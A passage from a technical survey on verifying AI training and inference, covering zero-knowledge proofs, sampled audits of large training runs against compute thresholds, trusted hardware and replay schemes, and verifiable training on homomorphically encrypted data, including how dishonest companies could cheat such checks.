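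*TensorZKP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up a general-purpose prover by using tensor cores, the circuits in graphics processors that multiply the matrices of neural networks. It reports a 36-fold speed-up over ordinary code on a graphics processor, but no test on a neural network.

The same is true of most such work. Of the 20 hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tried on neural networks, all of them convolutional, and one of these existed only as a simulation. None of the 20 was built specifically for the lookups that neural networks need. Even if a chip did everything in VeriLoRA except the lookups instantly, proofs would be only about three or four times as fast.

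Some published speeds are projections. *NanoZK* reports that proving an answer from GPT-2, a small language model, would take about two minutes with 12 graphics processors working in parallel. This figure comes from applying a single speed-up factor to part of the time measured on ordinary processors. The tests covered attention layers only up to a width of 256, a third of GPT-2's, and complete layers only up to 128. *NanoZK* clearly labels the figure as a projection, and a company should not use it to plan a budget.

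In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang give the most optimistic figure, which is also an estimate. They expect a single-digit percentage of extra work during training, even for the largest models, but their design proves only a sample of the training steps.

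## Sampling a very large run instead of proving every step

Some laws classify an AI model by how much computation went into training it, and regulators have to take the developer's word for the amount. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. An American executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of $10^{26}$. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European, American and voluntary British regimes all lacked an independent way to verify the reported figures.

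Training computation is an attractive basis for rules because developers need it and large amounts are hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the amount used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months for a decade. States could also limit training computation by treaty, but they would need better evidence than a rival's own report. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development.

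The training runs in this section are far larger than any that the systems in earlier sections can prove. Training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's language model with 405 billion weights, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations on 16,384 graphics processors. Published estimates of the cost of such runs range from 60 to 120 million dollars.

### How bad is the overhead?

Researchers who study such rules have doubted that zero-knowledge proofs are practical for large AI models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which Yonadav Shavit wrote that these techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" such as long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

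*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific figure, estimating the overhead at about 500,000 times. The estimate assumes that zkLLM produces one token in the 803 seconds it needs to prove a pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Without a proof, the same model on the same type of processor produces 668 tokens per second, so the overhead is 803 × 668, or about 536,000 times.

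This is a rough estimate for answering questions, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as an overhead for training. It is a poor guide to training because each training step processes all the tokens of a text in one pass, and zkLLM can also prove a pass over 2,048 tokens at once. The overhead of 230 to 1,400 times calculated for VeriLoRA in the previous section is more relevant. Even at 230 times, proving a $100 million run would cost $23 billion, so the sceptics' conclusion still holds.

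Baker and colleagues also object that existing proofs reveal the network design.

### What a random sample can detect

An auditor who cannot afford a proof of every step can ask for proofs of a few random ones. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the steps is false. A randomly chosen step is correct with probability $1-f$, so $k$ independent choices all miss the false steps with probability $(1-f)^k$. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

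$$P = 1-(1-f)^k$$

For a run of a million steps, this gives:

| False steps | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Chance of detection with 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 26% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 1% |

If a fraction $f$ of the steps are false, an auditor needs about $3/f$ random checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one, however long the run is. Sampling is therefore very efficient against widespread cheating. If only one step in a million-step run is false, the approximation no longer holds, and the auditor would have to check 950,000 different steps for the same chance.

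The company could cheat with a single false step. It could follow the declared procedure for half the run, replace all the weights with those of a stolen network, and then continue the procedure from those weights.

The formula also assumes that the company commits to its records before it learns which steps the auditor will choose. If the company cannot produce the records for a chosen step, the auditor must count the check as failed. Otherwise the company could hide a false step by claiming that a disk failure destroyed its records.

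Two early systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, used sampling to check a cloud service's training. Balan and colleagues explain that the customer challenges the service to prove randomly chosen iterations, which gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a full one. For a small image classifier and batches of 128 images, VeriML reports 16.7 seconds for proving, 1.2 seconds for checking and 1.5 seconds for the computation itself. If these times are for one iteration, proving 300 out of 100,000 iterations would take 84 minutes instead of 19 days for all of them.

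### A design for the largest runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a sampling system for *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. They designed it for *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. It works as follows:

1. The company writes a specification of one complete training step, including the network design, the number formats, the order of additions and the seed for shuffling. It keeps this private and publishes only a hash that also covers the data and the starting weights:

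$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\|\, \text{root}(\text{data}) \,\|\, \text{root}(W_0)\big)$$

2. The auditor commits to a secret random seed for choosing the later checks.
3. The auditor also picks random records from the committed data. The company trains on them for one step from $W_0$ and proves that it followed the specification. This *genesis proof* ties the published hash to a computation that really took place.
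4. During training, the company's processors hash six tables of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The company publishes the roots of these Merkle trees in a chain and stores the weights.
5. Devices on the network cables, called *taps*, hash the messages that pass between the company's machines.
6. The auditor signs the end of the chain, after which the company can no longer change it, and then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the company has to prove.
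7. The company repeats the chosen computations on its own processors and feeds the values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that runs other programs and proves that it ran them correctly.

The taps are necessary because the company produces all the other evidence itself. Without them, it could invent consistent records for a run that never happened. The auditor owns the taps in the stronger version of the design, while in the weaker one the company's network cards do the hashing and sign the results.

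The virtual machine checks one entry in a layer's output without repeating the training step. It confirms that the inputs, weights and claimed output match the published roots, then recomputes the entry and applies the activation function. If the value was sent between machines, the virtual machine also looks for it in the tap's record of the message.

These checks use the same floating-point arithmetic as the training, which avoids the fixed-point conversion described earlier. Large models usually multiply numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format, and add up the products in 32 bits. The virtual machine has a ready-made circuit for this arithmetic, including the rounding. The circuit uses about 90 constraints, or elementary equations, for each multiplication and addition. An activation function needs far fewer, because a lookup table can cover every 16-bit input.

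At 90 constraints each, checking everything is out of the question. A forward and backward pass over 2,048 tokens takes three multiplications per weight and token, so for 405 billion weights

$$3 \times 405 \times 10^9 \times 2048 \times 90 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{17}$$

constraints. At the assumed speed of a million constraints per second per processor, 1,024 processors would need about seven years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore also sample within each step. They check 4,605 random entries of each matrix product, which reduces the time to about seven hours. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about $10^{-20}$. If only one of 33 million entries is wrong, the chance of finding it is about 0.01%.

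Attention is harder to check because fast programs never store its intermediate values. The virtual machine has to recompute the whole operation for each sampled output, so the design checks only 500 entries. If 1% of the entries are wrong, this still has a 99.3% chance of finding an error.

### Measurements and estimates

Nobody has built the complete system. The main figures have very different levels of support:

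| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | 1.6%, 3.9% and 8.2% for texts of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens | Measured with 7 billion weights on eight processors |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimated for an optimised program; a simpler one added 1.6% to 3.3% |
| Total extra work during training | About 2% to 10% | Estimated for 405 billion weights |
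| Proof of one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 processors, or 14,000 dollars | Estimated |
| All sampled proofs for a 100-million-dollar run | 326,000 dollars | Estimated |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated in June 2026 |

Training must be exactly repeatable because the company has to reproduce its published hashes when the auditor challenges it. The measured slowdown from exact repeatability grows with the length of the text, mainly because of the backward pass through attention. The measurements cover only one way of dividing the work between processors, but large runs often also split single matrix products across the processors in one machine. For large messages, the repeatable methods of combining those results reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%, and the program proposed to fix this does not yet exist.

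The $326,000 budget buys much weaker evidence than the paper's main security calculation assumes. In that calculation, the auditor checks 1,000 steps, so if 1% of the run's steps are false, the chance of missing them all is only 0.004%. The budget covers only ten full steps, which would detect such cheating about 10% of the time. It also covers 10,000 checks of single operations and 600 larger partial checks, but these can miss a step that is false in only one place. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost $14 million, more than the entire estimated overhead during training.

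The proof of a "full" step also seems to cover only a small slice of one. The calculation assumes 2,048 tokens, but a run of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations on 405 billion weights processes about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 156 million for each of the 100,000 steps in the paper's budget. The auditor would have to sample slices as well as steps, which adds another way to miss an error. The company would also have to prove that it added up the gradients from all the slices correctly.

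Storage is a similar problem. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so storing 100 steps, as proposed, takes 81 terabytes, which a large data centre can easily provide. Storing all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The company could instead recompute old steps from occasional checkpoints, or the auditor could finish checking each group of steps before the company deletes it. Checking in groups needs a new secret seed for each group, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not worked out the full security proof for it.

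#### What is still missing

The design does not yet cover *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their weights, or reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored answers. Both are increasingly important for the most capable models. The design also leaves out training across several data centres, and its taps cannot capture messages between processors in the same machine.

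Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They regard a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in real floating-point arithmetic as the riskiest, because failure would force them to redesign the protocol. Kaizen and zkDL have proved backward passes for 10 million weights, but only in fixed-point arithmetic. Another open problem is matching the messages a tap captures with the tables the company hashed, because the communication software has no stable public format for them.

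Hardware faults could also make an honest company look guilty. At the fault rates the paper cites, a run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000 undetected calculation errors. An auditor who finds one incorrect step therefore cannot immediately infer fraud, and a cheating company could try to make its changes look like random faults.

### Hiding computation from the auditor

A company that wants to appear to stay below a legal threshold has to hide a lot of work, which is usually easier to detect than a single false step. The proposed proofs include a running total of operations and check it against a declared maximum. The run above averaged $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations per step. At that rate, a company that promised to stay below $10^{25}$ operations would have to stop after 26,315 steps.

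The company could try to use more data than it committed to. If it trains on $\alpha$ times the declared amount, only a fraction $1/\alpha$ of its inputs come from the committed set. The chance that $Q$ random checks find an undeclared input is

$$P = 1-\alpha^{-Q}$$

Detecting ten times the declared data with 99% probability takes two checks, detecting twice the data takes seven, and detecting 10% extra takes 49. Opening the company's commitment to its weights would reveal layers larger than declared, and extra training steps would appear as extra messages at the taps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all these checks would cost 15,000 to 25,000 dollars.

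That takes little compute, but the argument doesn't address an easier way to cheat. The genesis proof shows that the company carried out one correct step from $W_0$, but not that $W_0$ was untrained. The company could spend $10^{26}$ operations elsewhere, declare the resulting weights as its starting point and then prove a small run that it carried out correctly. The paper lists proving where the starting weights came from as a future upgrade. In principle, the specification could require the company to generate them from a public seed.

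Even with that fix, the company could switch to secretly trained weights at a single step in the middle. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps, the auditor will miss the switch 99% of the time. The later inputs, messages and step count would look normal.

A proof about one run also cannot rule out another run. Baker and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the declared work was reported accurately, whether known data centres did undeclared work, and whether there are hidden data centres. For the last two questions, they suggest comparing power use with the declared computation, tracking chips from the factory onwards, and protecting whistleblowers. A regulator needs some evidence of this kind to enforce a limit on a developer's total computation, however good the proofs are.

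### Does the PCP theorem help?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues present their design as an extension of the PCP theorem, a result from the 1990s about *probabilistically checkable proofs*. It applies to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Under the theorem, a prover can rewrite such a solution so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. If no solution exists, the verifier rejects any supposed proof at least half the time, and repeating the check makes the chance of error as small as desired.

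The theorem depends on rewriting the proof in an encoding that spreads the effect of every mistake over a large part of it. The multilinear extension described earlier does something similar, since changing one entry of a table changes the extension at nearly every point. A training log does not have this property, so checking a few of its steps would probably miss one false step in a million.

Hashing the log doesn't change this, because the auditor still has to open an entry to discover that it was wrong from the start. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) discusses a test that follows a random path through a committed record of a network's calculations. It likewise points out that the commitment alone doesn't guarantee that the record is genuine, because the adversary makes the commitment.

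The appendix to the proposal describes this limitation, calling the method "detection-grade" and giving the auditor a probability of about $k/T$ of catching a single targeted false step, where $T$ is the total number of steps. The formal security bound therefore includes the chance that the auditor misses every false step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest recursive proofs of all the steps as a remedy, but these would bring back much of the computation that sampling avoids. The PCP theorem inspired the design but provides none of its security.

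### Repeating the work or trusting the chips

An auditor can also check a sampled step by running it again. This takes far less computation than proving the step, but whoever reruns it needs access to the data and weights. Baker and colleagues suggest a *trusted cluster*, a small computing facility that both sides guard. The auditor supplies and secures the chips, while the company controls what information leaves the building.

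*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) develops this idea for treaties between rival states. The working draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, also uses network taps, commitments and random challenges. The inspected country keeps the original records and sends the other side only signed hashes. When challenged, it feeds the selected records into an isolated facility on its own territory, which repeats the work and releases only an answer in an agreed format. Neither country has to trust the other's chips, because separately built devices repeat the calculations and compare the results.

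Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as plan B, to replace the isolated facility if the proofs mature enough. That order makes sense for a system meant to be ready within months, since the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would take about three years even by their own estimate. Both designs can use much of the same equipment, so a country could start by repeating the work and switch to proofs later.

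Cankaya justifies sampling by assuming that cheaters want to avoid detection. They won't cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds their expected gain. For a single false step with a 1% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the gain. Deterrence also requires that a failed check be clear evidence of cheating, so the draft calls for an agreed procedure to distinguish faults from fraud.

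*Optimistic replay* can catch a single false step. Everyone accepts the company's result unless an auditor repeats the whole run and gets a different one. If that happens, the two sides compare hashes of their saved checkpoints, starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the section in which they disagree. In a run of a million steps, they find the first disputed step after about 20 comparisons, and a referee has to repeat only that step.

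Checking training by repeating it works only if honest parties get identical results. The 2024 paper on optimistic verifiable training has the trainer compute with extra precision, round the results, and record which way each value was rounded if it was close to a rounding boundary. The auditor follows these records, so small differences between chips do not accumulate. But repeating the whole run roughly doubles the computation, and the auditor sees all the data and weights.

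Trusted hardware moves the check into the chips that do the training. A chip could sign a record of which program it ran on which data, without revealing either to the auditor. This could cover every step with little overhead, but both sides would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. Baker and colleagues caution that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing technologies in 2024. They also note that replacing four million insecure processors at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

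Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari also includes cryptographic proofs of training among the least mature of the tools a treaty would need.

| Method | Whom the auditor has to trust | Whom the company has to trust with its secrets | Can it catch one false step? |
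|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every step | No person or company, if the cryptography is sound and nobody kept a setup trapdoor | Nobody outside the company | Yes |
| Sampled proofs with network taps | Whoever builds, installs and guards the taps | Whoever builds the taps, which see its messages | Only if the sample includes it |
| Sampled repetition in an isolated facility | The auditor's own devices and the guards | The guards and whoever controls what leaves the facility | Only if the sample includes it |
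| Optimistic replay | At least one auditor who repeats the whole run honestly, and the referee | Every auditor who repeats the run | Yes |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and whoever guards it | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Yes, if the chip is secure and records everything |

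## Adding homomorphic encryption: proofs about training on encrypted data

Suppose the law also forbids the hospital group to show its records to the company. The proofs described so far don't work here, because the prover needs every record in readable form. The company could still train the model using homomorphic encryption. It would encrypt the starting weights with the hospital group's public key, which allows encryption but not decryption. It would then compute each gradient update on the group's encrypted records and return the final weights for the group to decrypt.

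*Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds differential privacy to this workflow. The data owner also draws and encrypts the random noise for every update, so the company can add the noise without learning its value.

A regulator who trusts neither side needs three proofs. First, the hospital group has to prove that the ciphertexts contain the committed records. The company then has to prove that it ran the declared procedure on those ciphertexts, which is by far the hardest of the three. Finally, the hospital group has to prove that it decrypted the final weights correctly.

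### Noise and how to control it

Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues, in *Verifiable FHE via Lattice-based SNARKs*, explain homomorphic encryption using a scheme called BGV. In a toy version with single numbers, the secret key is $s$, and a ciphertext for the message $m$ consists of a random number $a$ and

$$b = -as + te + m \pmod q$$

where $e$ is a small random number, the *noise*. Take $q = 1009$, $t = 10$ and $s = 123$. To encrypt 3, the hospital group might draw $a = 400$ and $e = 2$, which gives $b = 264$. To decrypt, it computes $b + as$ and takes the remainder modulo 1009 that lies between −504 and 504. The result is 23, and its remainder modulo 10 is the message, 3. A second ciphertext, with $a = 700$, $e = 1$ and $b = 688$, decrypts to 14 and so to the message 4.

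If the company adds the two ciphertexts, the result decrypts to 23 + 14 = 37, which stands for 7. If it multiplies them, the result decrypts to 23 × 14 = 322, which stands for 2, the correct product modulo 10, but the noise has grown from 2 and 1 to 32. If the company then squares the product, the result should stand for 4. But the noise has made the true value, 103,684, too large for the modulus, so it wraps round to −243, which stands for the wrong message, 7.

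Multiplication also makes the ciphertext longer, because

$$(b + as)(b' + a's) = bb' + (ab' + a'b)\,s + aa'\,s^2$$

has three parts instead of two. Multiplying two such products would give five. *Relinearization* brings the number back to two, using an extra key that the hospital group publishes, essentially an encryption of $s^2$. *Modulus switching* then divides the ciphertext by a factor and rounds it. This shrinks the noise but leaves a smaller modulus, so the company can only do a limited number of multiplications in a row.

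When the modulus is nearly used up, the company can refresh the ciphertext by *bootstrapping*. It runs the decryption formula under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and gets a new ciphertext that encrypts the same message and allows more multiplications.

Most recent work on encrypted training uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic with real numbers. CKKS numbers carry a scale, like the fixed-point numbers described earlier, and the company has to rescale after each multiplication, which uses up part of the modulus. The noise in CKKS is part of the result's rounding error, and *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) points out that bootstrapping restores the modulus but doesn't remove this error.

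### Why ciphertexts are so large

Practical schemes replace $a$ and $b$ with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients. A CKKS ciphertext with $N$ coefficients per polynomial can hold $N/2$ values. For $N = 32{,}768$ and an 800-bit modulus, its size is

$$2 \times 32{,}768 \times 800 \text{ bits} \approx 6.6 \text{ MB}$$

When all 16,384 places in a ciphertext are filled, each value takes 400 bytes, 100 times the size of a 32-bit number. A ciphertext that holds a single weight still takes 6.6 megabytes.

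Long chains of multiplications account for most of this size. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, avoid such chains by sending intermediate results back to the data owner. Uploading 2,048 one-byte values then takes about 10 kilobytes, less than five times their original size.

An operation on a CKKS ciphertext acts on all its places at once. To add values in different places, the company has to rotate the ciphertext. For example, rotating (1, 2, 3, 4) by two places and adding it to the original gives (4, 6, 4, 6). Rotating that result by one place and adding again gives the total, 10, in every place. Summing 16,384 values takes 14 rotations, and each one needs a step similar to relinearization.

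### Training without seeing anything

The company can only add and multiply. It cannot compute ReLU directly, because it cannot see whether an encrypted number is negative. Pirillo and Colombo use $z^2 + z$ instead, whose derivative is $2z + 1$. (Their printed formula for the backward pass puts the incoming gradient where $z$ should be and leaves out the multiplication by that gradient. The software presumably does it correctly, but a proof of the printed formula would certify the wrong procedure.)

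Polynomial substitutes are accurate only within a certain range. In the two-patient example, the middle piece of the activation function was the score plus 1/2. If the company used this piece for every patient, a score of 3 would give a probability of 3.5. Zhou and colleagues found that a badly chosen range can make training diverge. They changed the loss so that the weights provably stay within known limits, and chose the polynomial to suit those limits.

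Limiting the weights also helps with differential privacy, because it limits each patient's influence and so lets Zhou and colleagues leave out gradient clipping. Clipping requires a comparison, a square root and a division, which would raise the number of consecutive multiplications per update from about 8 to about 24. Their models lose at most 1.82% in accuracy compared with ordinary differentially private training.

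The company cannot see the loss either, so it has to set the learning rate and the number of updates in advance or ask the hospital group to decrypt intermediate results.

### The largest encrypted training runs

These are some of the largest published experiments. None includes a proof.

| System | Model | Does the data owner help during training? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBoot (2025) | Networks with one or two hidden layers | No | 190 to 630 seconds per update |
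| CKKS-TRAIN (2026) | Network with about 6,800 weights | No | 49 minutes for 1,000 updates |
| Encryption-friendly transformer (2024) | Two-layer language model, LoRA | No | 61 seconds per update |
| Private LoRA (2025) | Llama model with 1 billion weights, LoRA | Yes | 58 minutes for one update on 16 tokens |

Pirillo and Colombo ran ReBoot on ordinary processors, where bootstrapping took up to 86% of the time. The smallest of their three networks needed 76 gigabytes of memory, and the largest needed 214. They checked on one network that encrypted and unencrypted training reached the same accuracy, then measured most of the other accuracies without encryption.

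CKKS-TRAIN comes from *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026). The network learned to recognise handwritten digits in ten passes over 4,800 small images, and reached 90.35% accuracy, against 90.41% for the same training without encryption. Training on a graphics processor was about 49 times as fast as an earlier run on an ordinary processor, which took almost 41 hours. Without encryption, the same training takes fewer than a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

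Mihara also estimates that breaking the encryption in ReBoot's released software would take about $2^{121.5}$ operations instead of the intended $2^{128}$. Such an attack is still impractical, but the gap means that speed comparisons between the two systems are not at equal security.

LoRA saves more work when a language model is trained on encrypted data than in ordinary training, because the large frozen matrices can stay unencrypted. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured 1.26 seconds for multiplying two encrypted matrices and 0.28 seconds if one of them is unencrypted. Using LoRA and replacing softmax with a simpler function reduced the time per update from 424 to 61 seconds. One pass over the training data still took 7 hours for a small task and 202 hours for the largest. The average test score was 0.66, compared with 0.71 for full fine-tuning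 without encryption.

In the system of Frery and colleagues, the server only multiplies encrypted values by the public weights of the base model. The data owner decrypts each result, applies the activation functions and updates the LoRA matrices itself, so the hospital group would have to stay online throughout. The time for one update grows in proportion to the length of the text, and would reach about five days for 2,048 tokens on the laptop graphics processor they used.

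Each of these networks either is far smaller than the hospital's or needs constant help from the data owner. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) identifies memory as a major bottleneck in most current designs for encrypted networks.

### What a dishonest company could do

Encryption doesn't force the company to use the records. The company has the public key, so it could encrypt any weights and return those. Knabenhans, Viand and colleagues (2024) note in *vFHE* that encrypted computation is expensive, which gives a server a financial reason to cheat this way. Honest mistakes are also harder to notice, because too much noise can turn a correct program's output into nonsense. Mihara, Zhou and colleagues, Rho and colleagues, and Frery and colleagues all assume that the server follows the protocol.

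A dishonest company could also attack the secrecy of the records. It could return the toy ciphertext with $b = 0$ and $a = 1$, which decrypts to $0 + 1 \times s$, the secret key itself. In the toy scheme this reveals only the key's last digit, but in some practical schemes the key consists of such small numbers that this reveals the whole key. The hospital group could easily spot this ciphertext, but the company could instead return, as "weights", one of the extra keys the group published for relinearization or bootstrapping. These are harder to spot because they are encryptions of the secret key that look like any other ciphertext. If the group shared the decrypted result, the company could recover the key and read every record.

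The company may not even need to see a decrypted result. Suppose it knows that the first toy ciphertext contains a 3, but not that $b + as$ is 23. It adds 480 to $b$, and the group decrypts 503, which still stands for 3. It then adds 490 instead. The sum, 513, wraps round to −496, which stands for 4. If the group complains only about the second result, the company learns that $b + as$ lies between 15 and 24. Since the message is 3, it must be 23. The company can then solve

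$$264 + 400s = 23 \pmod{1009}$$

and finds $s = 123$.

Cryptographers call this a *reaction attack*. According to Knabenhans and colleagues, such attacks are practical against all modern schemes and can need very few reactions. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) covers CKKS, the scheme most often used for training. The hospital group therefore needs to check the company's work before decrypting anything.

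CKKS also carries a risk even when the company is honest, because the error in a decrypted value depends on the secret key. Knabenhans and colleagues warn that a single decrypted result can be enough to recover the key. If the company will receive the finished network, the group should first add fresh noise to the weights to hide this error.

### Proving every operation on the ciphertexts

The most direct solution is for the company to prove that it carried out each operation on the ciphertexts correctly. It doesn't need the unencrypted records for this, because the inputs are the ciphertexts. The hospital group can check the proof before decrypting the result, and anyone else can check it too if the proof system allows public verification.

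Homomorphic encryption and most proof systems are difficult to combine because they use different kinds of numbers. A proof system usually works in a single prime field, while a ciphertext consists of polynomials modulo a very large composite number $Q$. Programs usually compute separately modulo each of $Q$'s small prime factors. For example, modulo 35 = 5 × 7, the number 17 becomes (2, 3) and 18 becomes (3, 4). Multiplying the pairs entry by entry gives (1, 5), which represents 26, the correct product modulo 35. The company could therefore prove the calculations modulo 5 and modulo 7 separately.

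Modulus switching breaks this separation. For example, dividing 26 by 5 and rounding gives 5. 26 leaves a remainder of 5 modulo 7 and 1 modulo 5. To get the rounded result in the calculation modulo 7, the company has to subtract the second remainder from the first before dividing by 5, so it needs a value from the calculation modulo 5. Relinearization also mixes the calculations, and fields have no rounding operation. Atapoor and colleagues divide the computation into layers, prove each layer modulo each prime, and pass the results to the next layer.

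The primes in homomorphic encryption typically have about 30 bits, while many efficient proof systems need a field of about 256 bits. Simulating the small primes in the large field would make the circuit much bigger. Atapoor and colleagues instead use proofs based on lattices, the mathematical structures behind homomorphic encryption, because these proofs also work with small primes. Like the encryption, the proofs should withstand quantum computers.

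They tested the system on a three-layer approximate neural network that computed answers on more than 100 ciphertexts. Proving took 167 seconds and checking took less than one second. They report that the earlier system in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) took 443 seconds to prove a single multiplication of two ciphertexts, without relinearization or modulus switching. Only a *designated verifier*, who holds a secret value, can check the newer proof. The hospital group could be that verifier, but it could not use the proof to convince the regulator.

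Knabenhans and colleagues built two tools, circomlib-FHE and zkOpenFHE, that automatically translate homomorphic computations into proof circuits. This automation is useful for training, where writing thousands of relinearizations by hand would be tedious.

Atapoor and colleagues say their method could handle bootstrapping in theory, but their test didn't include it. Thibault and Walter proved one complete bootstrapping operation in *Towards Verifiable FHE in Practice* (2024). They used TFHE, a scheme that refreshes one small value at a time, and the proof took about 20 minutes. Mihara's run on the ordinary processor needed 4,000 bootstrapping operations. At 20 minutes each, proving them one after another would take about 56 days. The real time would probably be much longer, because each of Mihara's operations refreshes thousands of values.

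### Hiding checks among the data

The hospital group can also hide a check inside the encrypted values. It picks a secret position, say 2, and replaces each value with a line that passes through the value at position 0 and through a secret check number at position 2. For the values 3 and 4 and the check numbers 9 and 6, the lines are

$$3 + 3Y \quad\text{and}\quad 4 + Y$$

The group encrypts the coefficients. To multiply 3 by 4, the company multiplies the two lines under encryption and gets $12 + 15Y + 3Y^2$. This equals 12, the answer, at position 0, and 54 at position 2, which matches 9 × 6. If the company changed the 12 to 13, the value at position 2 would become 55 and the group would notice. The company doesn't know the secret position, so it could only make a change that is zero there by guessing.

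This avoids proofs about relinearization, modulus switching and bootstrapping, since these operations do not change the encrypted message. VERITAS, a 2024 software library by Chatel and colleagues, uses such checks. They report that it less than triples the computation in their data analysis examples.

The serious drawback for training is that the hospital group would have to repeat the whole run on the check numbers, just as it has to multiply 9 by 6 itself to know that the correct check value is 54. If the group has enough computing power to repeat the training without encryption, it could train the network itself without the company's computers. Viand and colleagues note that in an early scheme of this type, verification took as much work as the original computation. A later scheme made verification faster but limited how many multiplications could follow one another.

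Also, only someone who knows the secret position can rely on the check. The regulator cannot, because the group could use its secrets to invent a matching result. The group also has to decrypt before it can check, so a rejection might give the company the reaction it needs for an attack. With CKKS, the group would have to allow for small differences because the results are approximate.

### Running the prover under encryption

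In the third approach, the company runs the proving program itself on encrypted data. The witness consists of ciphertexts, and so does much of the proof. The hospital group decrypts the proof and checks it like any other. The proof is of a statement about the unencrypted values, such as "these weights follow from these records", so the company doesn't have to prove that it did relinearization or bootstrapping correctly.

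Two systems from 2024 show that this can work for moderately large statements. *HELIOPOLIS*, by Aranha, Costache and colleagues, runs one central part of a hash-based proof under encryption. For 4,096 encrypted polynomials, the main phase took 5.4 seconds on 32 processor threads, and checking took about 12 milliseconds. *Blind zkSNARKs for Private Proof Delegation and Verifiable Computation over Encrypted Data*, by Gama, Heydari Beni and colleagues, extends this to a complete proof system. It reports that a server can prove a statement with about a million constraints in 20 minutes without seeing the witness.

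At first, only the key holder can check the proof. Gama and colleagues make it publicly verifiable by adding a proof that the key holder decrypted it correctly. This would suit the hospital case, because the regulator would receive a proof about the committed records without needing to see any ciphertexts.

A training run is much larger than these tests. With one constraint per multiplication, Mihara's small digit classifier would need about 650 times as many constraints as the million-constraint test, and rounding would add more. These proofs require exact finite-field arithmetic, so the company would have to use a different scheme from CKKS. For each rescaling, it would also have to compute the quotients, remainders and digits under encryption. This takes very little computation for a prover that can see the numbers, but under encryption it takes many multiplications in a row.

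| Approach | Whom it convinces | Largest test described here |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of each ciphertext operation | Anyone, or only a designated verifier, depending on the proof system | A three-layer network's answers on more than 100 ciphertexts, proved in 167 seconds |
| Check hidden in the data | Only the holder of the secret check | VERITAS's data analyses, with less than three times the computation |
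| Prover run under encryption | The key holder, or anyone if there is also a proof of decryption | A statement with about a million constraints, proved in 20 minutes |

### What the regulator could accept today

No one appears to have published a proof of a complete encrypted training run, even for a network as small as Mihara's. The largest obstacle is that the overheads of encryption and proving multiply. If proving took 1,000 times as long as the encrypted computation, Mihara's 49 minutes would become 34 days. Research funding is also going to simpler tasks. According to CORDIS's *Protecting sensitive data from malicious tampering*, the European project VERIFHE plans an open-source library for verifiable homomorphic encryption, with a demonstration that covers a model's answers but not its training.

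Trusted hardware, covered in the previous section, is one substitute for these proofs. Viand and colleagues compare their proofs with running the homomorphic computation in a protected part of a processor. If someone breaks the chip's protection, its signature can no longer be trusted, but the patient records remain encrypted. However, the large ciphertexts may not fit into the chip's protected memory.

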